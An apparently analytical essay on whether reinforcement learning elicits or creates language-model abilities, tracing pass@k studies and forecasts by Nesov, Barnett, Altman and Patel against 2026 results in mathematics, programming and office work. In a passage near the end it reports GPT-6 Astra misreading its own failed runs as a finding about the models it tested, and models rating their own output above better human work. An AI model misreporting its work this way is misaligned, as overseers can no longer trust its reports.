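Cheng and colleagues found some programming problems that a model solved only before RL and others that it solved only afterward. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After RL on mathematics and programming, every program the model wrote was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model always failed, while the trained model succeeded 74 times.

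A language model then classified the strategies in 16 responses per question, for 240 questions. Qwen3-14B used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before RL on mathematics and 2.66 after it. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Some of these strategies may be new, but 16 responses are too few to tell. A strategy that the base model uses in 2% of its responses would be missing from such a sample 72% of the time.

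The account shows that RL can broaden coverage without producing new strategies. It assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it does not rule out that RL sometimes produces new ones.

The narrow form of the elicitation claim, that RL often raises accuracy while reducing coverage, has held up fairly well for mathematics in small open models. The coverage losses are often only a few percentage points, and on AIME they may come from guessing or chance. The stronger claim, that base models always overtake RL-trained models at large k, is false, since BoxNet and some programming results contradict it even on the measure that Yue and colleagues chose.

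### Forecasts based on the claim

Yue and colleagues described existing methods and did not forecast progress. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, made a forecast in a 2025 post, *Slowdown After 2028*. He wrote that reasoning training "might be mostly eliciting capabilities from the base model". He also expected growth in pretraining compute to slow after about 2029, when funding could no longer keep up unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. He expected natural text to run out at around the same time. Repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050.

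Nesov forecast that AI might take decades to reach the crucial thresholds if RL did not create sufficiently general new abilities and if pretraining at the level of about 2030 and simple improvements to the software around models were not enough either. He did not forecast that gains from RL would stop in 2025 or 2026.

Some people concluded that the growth of RL was a one-time boost and that progress would soon depend on pretraining again. The coverage results support this only if small models and short runs are a good guide to the largest ones. Yue and colleagues' run had 450 steps of 1,024 attempts, or about 460,000 attempts in total, less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. It also went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, which might explain a little of the late loss in coverage, judging by Tan and colleagues' results.

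Developers can also work against the narrowing. When its model's choices become too predictable during RL, Microsoft AI's algorithm lets unlikely tokens from successful attempts gain probability faster. The company also found that solutions from several stages of RL made a better starting point for further training than solutions from the last stage alone, possibly because they were more varied. Yue and colleagues tried to restore variety by making the trained model's choices more random. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k.

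The forecast of a one-time boost also assumes that developers keep building on equally good base models, but newer ones may be much larger. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov guesses that GPT-5 was GPT-4o with more RL and had perhaps 600 billion parameters, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra probably have 10 to 20 trillion, or 17 to 33 times as many. He says the total parameters of language models probably grew faster in the year to September 2026 than in any other year, past or future. These are an outsider's estimates, but if they are roughly right, the base model's limit rose a great deal just as the forecast slowdown was due.

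### How much there is to elicit

Even with a fixed base model, elicitation could bring large gains. On Yue and colleagues' 821 test problems, the base model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts (pass@256), while the trained model solved 28.3% in a single attempt (pass@1) after 450 steps. A method that made the model reliably solve every problem in that 69.1% would add about 41 percentage points. Yue and colleagues described existing algorithms as far from optimal because of this gap.

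RL can improve results even more on long tasks. A comment in *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a LessWrong discussion of the work, gives the example of a task with 20 steps. If a base model gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts and needs around 700,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If RL makes each step 95% reliable, the model completes the task 36% of the time. For anyone who wants the task done, this is a new capability, even though the model may have learned nothing new about any single step.

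A model cannot make that improvement through RL on the full task alone, because it would almost never earn a reward. But it can start with easier tasks. Microsoft AI, for example, makes up to 128 attempts at each problem and trains only on those that the model solves between 10% and 80% of the time. A task with a one-in-a-million success rate is far outside that range. But if training on shorter tasks makes each step 90% reliable, the model completes the 20-step task 12% of the time and can begin to learn from it directly. A series of such stages could take a model well beyond what anyone could sample from its base model, even if RL only reinforced what the model could already sometimes do.

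Another commenter in the same discussion objected that people had hoped RL would let models improve themselves in a continuing cycle, not just produce a nontrivial improvement. The 20-step example does not show that such a cycle is possible. At some point, the steps may require knowledge or ideas that the base model lacks, and greater reliability would not supply them. The example does show that RL could produce very large gains on tasks people care about even if it only elicits what the base model can already do.

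### The comparison that leading developers have not published

A good test would sample a leading reasoning model and its base model many times on new problems whose answers are hard to guess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not appear to have published results from such a test. Outsiders can't run it for most of these models because the companies don't offer access to the base models.

In 2024, DeepSeek's researchers saw pass@1 rise without a matching rise in pass@k while they were developing the RL algorithm later used for R1. According to Yue and colleagues, the DeepSeek study covered one model and two mathematics tests, so it did not test a frontier system.

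Meta came somewhat closer with Muse Spark, concluding from the rise in the model's pass@16 that RL was improving reliability "without compromising reasoning diversity". But 16 attempts are too few to show this. In the example with 100 problems, RL raises pass@16 from 56% to 70% even though the trained model can no longer solve 30 of the problems at all.

Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 would be especially useful to test. The company tried to remove AI-generated text from the pretraining data and began RL without showing the model any reasoning traces. If the base model reasoned well at large k, that could not have come from imitating other reasoning models, an explanation that is harder to rule out for Qwen. Microsoft AI's published RL training curves show pass@1.

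The closest thing to a test on a frontier model is a preliminary experiment by Yue and colleagues with Magistral Medium, a June 2025 model from the French company Mistral. They presented it in a talk at the NeurIPS conference, where their paper was a runner-up for best paper. They described the model as close to the frontier in reasoning and said their conclusion held for it too, which weakens the objection that the effect exists only in small models. They still restricted their main conclusion to RL "in the open-source community", and proposed larger models, more varied problems and better exploration as ways to get past the base model's limits.

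Nobody outside OpenAI can check where the pass@k curves of its reasoning models and their base models cross, or whether they cross at all, so outsiders can only reason from assumptions. Nesov, in *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*, supposed that o3 and its base model would solve equal numbers of problems at around 200 attempts. If so, o3's pass@50 might equal its base model's pass@100. RL would then only halve the number of attempts needed at that point, although it could reduce it far more at k = 1.

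### What has happened to the gains since

The forecast that gains would soon stop has been wrong so far. The rise in the ECI had not slowed by mid-2026, more than a year after Yue and colleagues' paper.

This does not refute the elicitation claim, because better base models could have supplied much of the improvement. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that a better base model also makes further RL more effective. The new mathematical proofs that models produced in 2026 do not refute the claim either. They show that the finished systems can prove things nobody had proved before, but not how often their base models would have found the same proofs.

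The record best fits a version of the claim in which pretraining strongly affects how far RL can go. This version is consistent with rapid progress for as long as base models keep improving. If Nesov is right that GPT-5 still used GPT-4o's pretraining, it is also consistent with a long period of gains without a new base model, since OpenAI released GPT-4o 15 months before GPT-5. Nesov's forecast depends on what happens when growth in pretraining slows, which he did not expect until about 2029.

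## Which tasks improved and which lagged

RL can only reward attempts that can be scored, so it should help most with tasks where scoring is easy. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI based two forecasts on this reasoning in early 2025. He thought AI would probably overtake the best mathematicians at proving theorems within about three years, and that AI workers able to operate a computer reliably would arrive significantly later.

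### Why cheap checking matters

A program graded each of R1-Zero's roughly five million attempts, and the whole RL run cost about $200,000. If a person earning $50 an hour had spent five minutes on each attempt, the grading alone would have cost about $21 million. Attempts at physical tasks are also slow. In Barnett's example, a robot arm can take several minutes to put a dish into a dishwasher. At five minutes each, five million attempts would take one robot about 48 years.

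Barnett defined "pure reasoning tasks" as those for which the pretraining text contains a lot of relevant information and a program, or a language model with reliable judgement, can easily check solutions. Mathematical proofs qualify, since a program called a proof assistant can check every logical step. He thought legal writing, theoretical science and financial modelling might benefit too, because good work in those fields can be easy to recognise. Professional video editing is a poor fit. Manuals explain the software, but little text describes how an editor judges a cut, and feedback on a single decision is slow and expensive. Barnett suspected that most economically valuable tasks were more like video editing than proofs.

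Easy checking also helps after training. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 10% of its attempts. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a proof assistant can pick out. Choosing the best of 50 versions of a video requires someone to watch them all. Greenblatt had underestimated this benefit for easily checked software. Because the benefit comes from inference compute, a big lead on checkable tasks doesn't by itself show that RL caused the lead.

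### Barnett's forecast about mathematics

Barnett estimated a roughly 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems on its own. In his test, the AI receives any mathematical statement and has 30 days to find a correct proof or disproof. It passes if its average success rate is higher than any individual mathematician would achieve in the same time.

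The most famous results of 2026 came more than a year before this forecast's deadline. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

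In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It was too long for anyone to referee by reading, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. This strongly supports Barnett's view that proof is a field where checking takes little effort.

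Both proofs concern problems that people chose, so they are weak evidence of the average success rate in Barnett's test. OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence. It consisted of 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, but partial progress would not count in Barnett's test. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

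No individual mathematician could plausibly settle 9% of such a list, even with 30 days for each problem. But the comparison favours the AI, because a list of unsolved problems leaves out everything people have already proved. A fair trial would also include statements of the kind mathematicians routinely prove, with proofs that were not in the model's training data.

Even in a fair trial, the AI would have a large advantage in breadth. A mathematician knows a few fields well, and 30 days is little time to learn another. Specialists might beat the AI in their own fields but lose on the average over all statements, which is what Barnett's test measures. The test is therefore easier for an AI to pass than the phrase "better than top mathematicians" suggests.

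Scores on FrontierMath also rose. The newsletter Latent Space reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of the benchmark, whereas the o3 preview had solved 25.2% of the problems in December 2024. FrontierMath mainly requires models to find answers that a program can check, so its scores are weaker evidence of how well models write proofs.

The results make it likely that AI already passes Barnett's test or is very close, about a year ahead of his deadline. His 3 in 5 odds now look cautious. The main doubt is about autonomy. Most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt, but Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end, when Claude got well ahead of him.

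### What the proofs show about RL

Barnett expected the leap in mathematics to come from rapid growth in both RL and runtime compute. He compared it to the years before 2016, when DeepMind surprised most forecasters by scaling up its Go program. He also predicted that developers would train models to work together in parallel, the way a company grows by hiring more people. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem fit that prediction well.

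It is also hard to tell from the proofs how much RL contributed. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had only a 0.03% chance of producing a proof, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95%, and a proof assistant could identify it. Real agents share results, so their attempts are not independent, but the example shows how a model that almost always fails can still solve a famous problem. With that many attempts, success depends on pass@k at a very large k, so the proofs cannot settle the elicitation claim.

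RL probably mattered, because a proof that takes days of work requires the long, self-correcting reasoning that developers have mostly used RL to teach. These proofs fit the forecast that checkable tasks would improve quickly, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from RL compute, because nobody has published results for the underlying base models with the same number of agents, the same proof assistant and the same human guidance.

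Fields whose work can be checked do not all advance equally either. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software index. A program can check much of the work in both fields, so the difference is more likely due to what each company chose to train for than to how hard the work is to check.

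### Altman's forecast about programming contests

Programming contest entries are also easy to check, because a program runs each one against hidden tests. In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an internal model ranked about 50th in the world among competitive programmers and might be first by the end of the year.

OpenAI entered models in three major programming contests in 2025. In July, its model came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour, a ten-hour contest on a single optimisation problem. In August, its system scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for secondary-school students, but five of the 330 human contestants did better. In September, its system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, the main contest for university teams, one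 more than the best human team.

Altman's forecast was right for the university contest and slightly too optimistic for the other two. He had only said "maybe", and a rise from about 50th place to first or second within the year is still close to what he described.

Like the proofs, the contest wins don't isolate the effect of RL. At the ICPC finals, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model selected which ones to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems and the experimental model solved the last and hardest, so OpenAI's perfect score relied on a second model and extra inference compute.

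### Work that people have to judge

Barnett's second forecast is harder to judge because he gave no date for reliable computer-using workers, and there are fewer tests of such work, most of them newer. His colleagues at Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the speed-up they had found might not extend to tasks that are hard to check. Even WeirdML, the only one of their measures that showed no speed-up, is scored by a program.

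Three later comparisons cover more realistic work:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI staff tasks, share of requirements met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) | 82% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, share of freelance projects done to a professional standard | 2.5% (best agent at launch) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, about eight months later) |
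| OSWorld 2.0, score on computer tasks | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The first of these began with an experiment in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents of early 2026 some of his own tasks. The agents failed all of them. By October, his colleagues had turned this into a test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the standard that Epoch AI applies to its own employees.

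A score of 65% on this test still means failure, because a manager would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so 65% need not mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style, while a staff designer's version was clean and simple.

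In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six recent models still fell short of the employee standard on every task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra although the two were roughly level on the ECI, so models with similar benchmark results can differ a great deal in how useful they are at work.

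The finding that no model passed any task makes the models look less capable than they are. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will tend to be ones that models fail.

The Remote Labor Index has the advantage of using paid work, with 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, including architecture, animation, audio and video. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The best score rose about sixfold, though the newer models also ran with better software. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance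 jobs* puts the latest figure at 16.1%, based on 218 of the projects. That would be 35 successes, while 15.8% would be 38 out of 240, so the small difference probably comes from the number of projects evaluated.

On computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Barnett's forecast was about reliable workers, and the model's score of 72.6% is well short of reliable. If it had a 72.6% chance of completing each task, independent of the others, it would complete five in a row only about 20% of the time.

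These percentages cannot be compared directly with the 97.6% on FrontierMath, because the designers of each test decide how hard it is. The best model scores 12% on Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel's *GDPx* (2026), a benchmark of professional work that includes software engineering and chip design, fields where programs can check much of the work. The low score is therefore better evidence that the tasks are difficult than that models lag on tasks that are hard to check.

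### How far the lag has held

Barnett predicted that AI would surpass the brightest people in abstract reasoning before it could operate office software reliably, and that is almost exactly what happened. In the same month that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, no model could do ordinary tasks at a research organisation to the organisation's standard.

The lag may be shorter than his wording suggested. The share of freelance projects done well rose sixfold in about eight months. If the tasks and grading were comparable, the best score on Epoch AI's tasks rose 17 points between two reports less than a month apart. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that the new model was almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He added that it still falls well behind people in parts of many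 tasks, and that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain these gaps. This standard also leaves out most jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many.

Barnett's explanation fits some of the failures better than others. It fits the cluttered charts, because clutter is a matter of taste and a program can't easily score it. It fits less well in one pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The empty answers were easy to detect, but avoiding the mistake required checking what had caused them, which researchers learn to do from experience.

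Companies can pay to make a task easier to check. No program can grade office work in general, but a programmer can build a copy of a spreadsheet application and write a script that inspects the finished file. AI developers have bought many such environments, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". That training could be RL, imitation of expert examples or both, so the model's progress in office work is not a clean test of the effect of RL compute.

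Using language models as graders is cheaper than building such scripts, and Barnett's definition allows it where their judgement is reliable. But the models in Hong's November test rated their own output above better human work. RL with such a grader would reward a model for what it already does, and more compute would not help.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a different explanation for the lag, arguing that models lack the human ability to learn on the job. Companies were paying an industry of suppliers to create environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel reasoned that this effort was pointless if models would soon learn such things by themselves, and that if they wouldn't, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to automate 95%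 of knowledge work, was not close.

Patel described a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objected that people are valuable at work because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job, even though laboratories prepare slides differently and tasks change. He accepted that it made sense to train models once on common tools such as browsers, but thought most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

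Patel was also sceptical about RL compute. He wrote that people were using pretraining's prestige to justify optimism about RL, even though pretraining had followed a clean public trend over many orders of magnitude and RL had no such trend. He cited Ord's estimate that another GPT-sized improvement would take a million times more RL compute. He expected human-level learning on the job to take perhaps another 5 to 10 years, and AGI to arrive within a decade or two.

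The most important objection Patel considered was that RL might first produce an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn like people. He called this "super implausible" because such a researcher would lack the learning abilities of a child. A commenter replied that the researcher would not need them, because if AI sped up ordinary research enough, 5 to 15 years of remaining work might take 1 to 3.

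Eleven months later, Patel had moved to a similar view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030 at the latest.

Some of his evidence came from inside the companies. He cited METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, and a report from Anthropic that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents over the summer from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. The OpenAI figure measures use, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement of faster progress.

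Progress in mathematics influenced Patel most. Models had gone from winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel agreed but drew the opposite conclusion, because AI had solved the problem without either ability.

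Patel then argued that this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one can explain why they work. Progress often comes from combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. An AI researcher he knows believes people could have invented it two years earlier.

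Patel's argument is weakest where it compares an experiment to a proof. A training run yields a number showing whether an idea worked, but that number can be expensive to obtain and misleading. For example, small RL runs would have led Khatri and colleagues to reject longer attempts and larger batches, although both improved results in large runs. Barnett had left much of AI research out of his pure reasoning tasks for a similar reason, and did not expect reasoning models to automate all of it within a few years. GPT-6 Astra's misread pilot experiment suggests that judging results is also still a problem. Patel's argument is stronger for well-specified work, such as making training code faster, where a program can measure the gain within minutes.

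Patel still holds his earlier view of how models learn. In mid-2026, he was still discussing with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson why real-world tasks don't fit into RL environments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days after his change of mind, he said that missing learning abilities do make current models less productive, and that it is naive to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His new forecast depends on AI research being checkable enough for models to take over, and on those models finding what is missing, so training on checkable tasks need not produce general ability directly.
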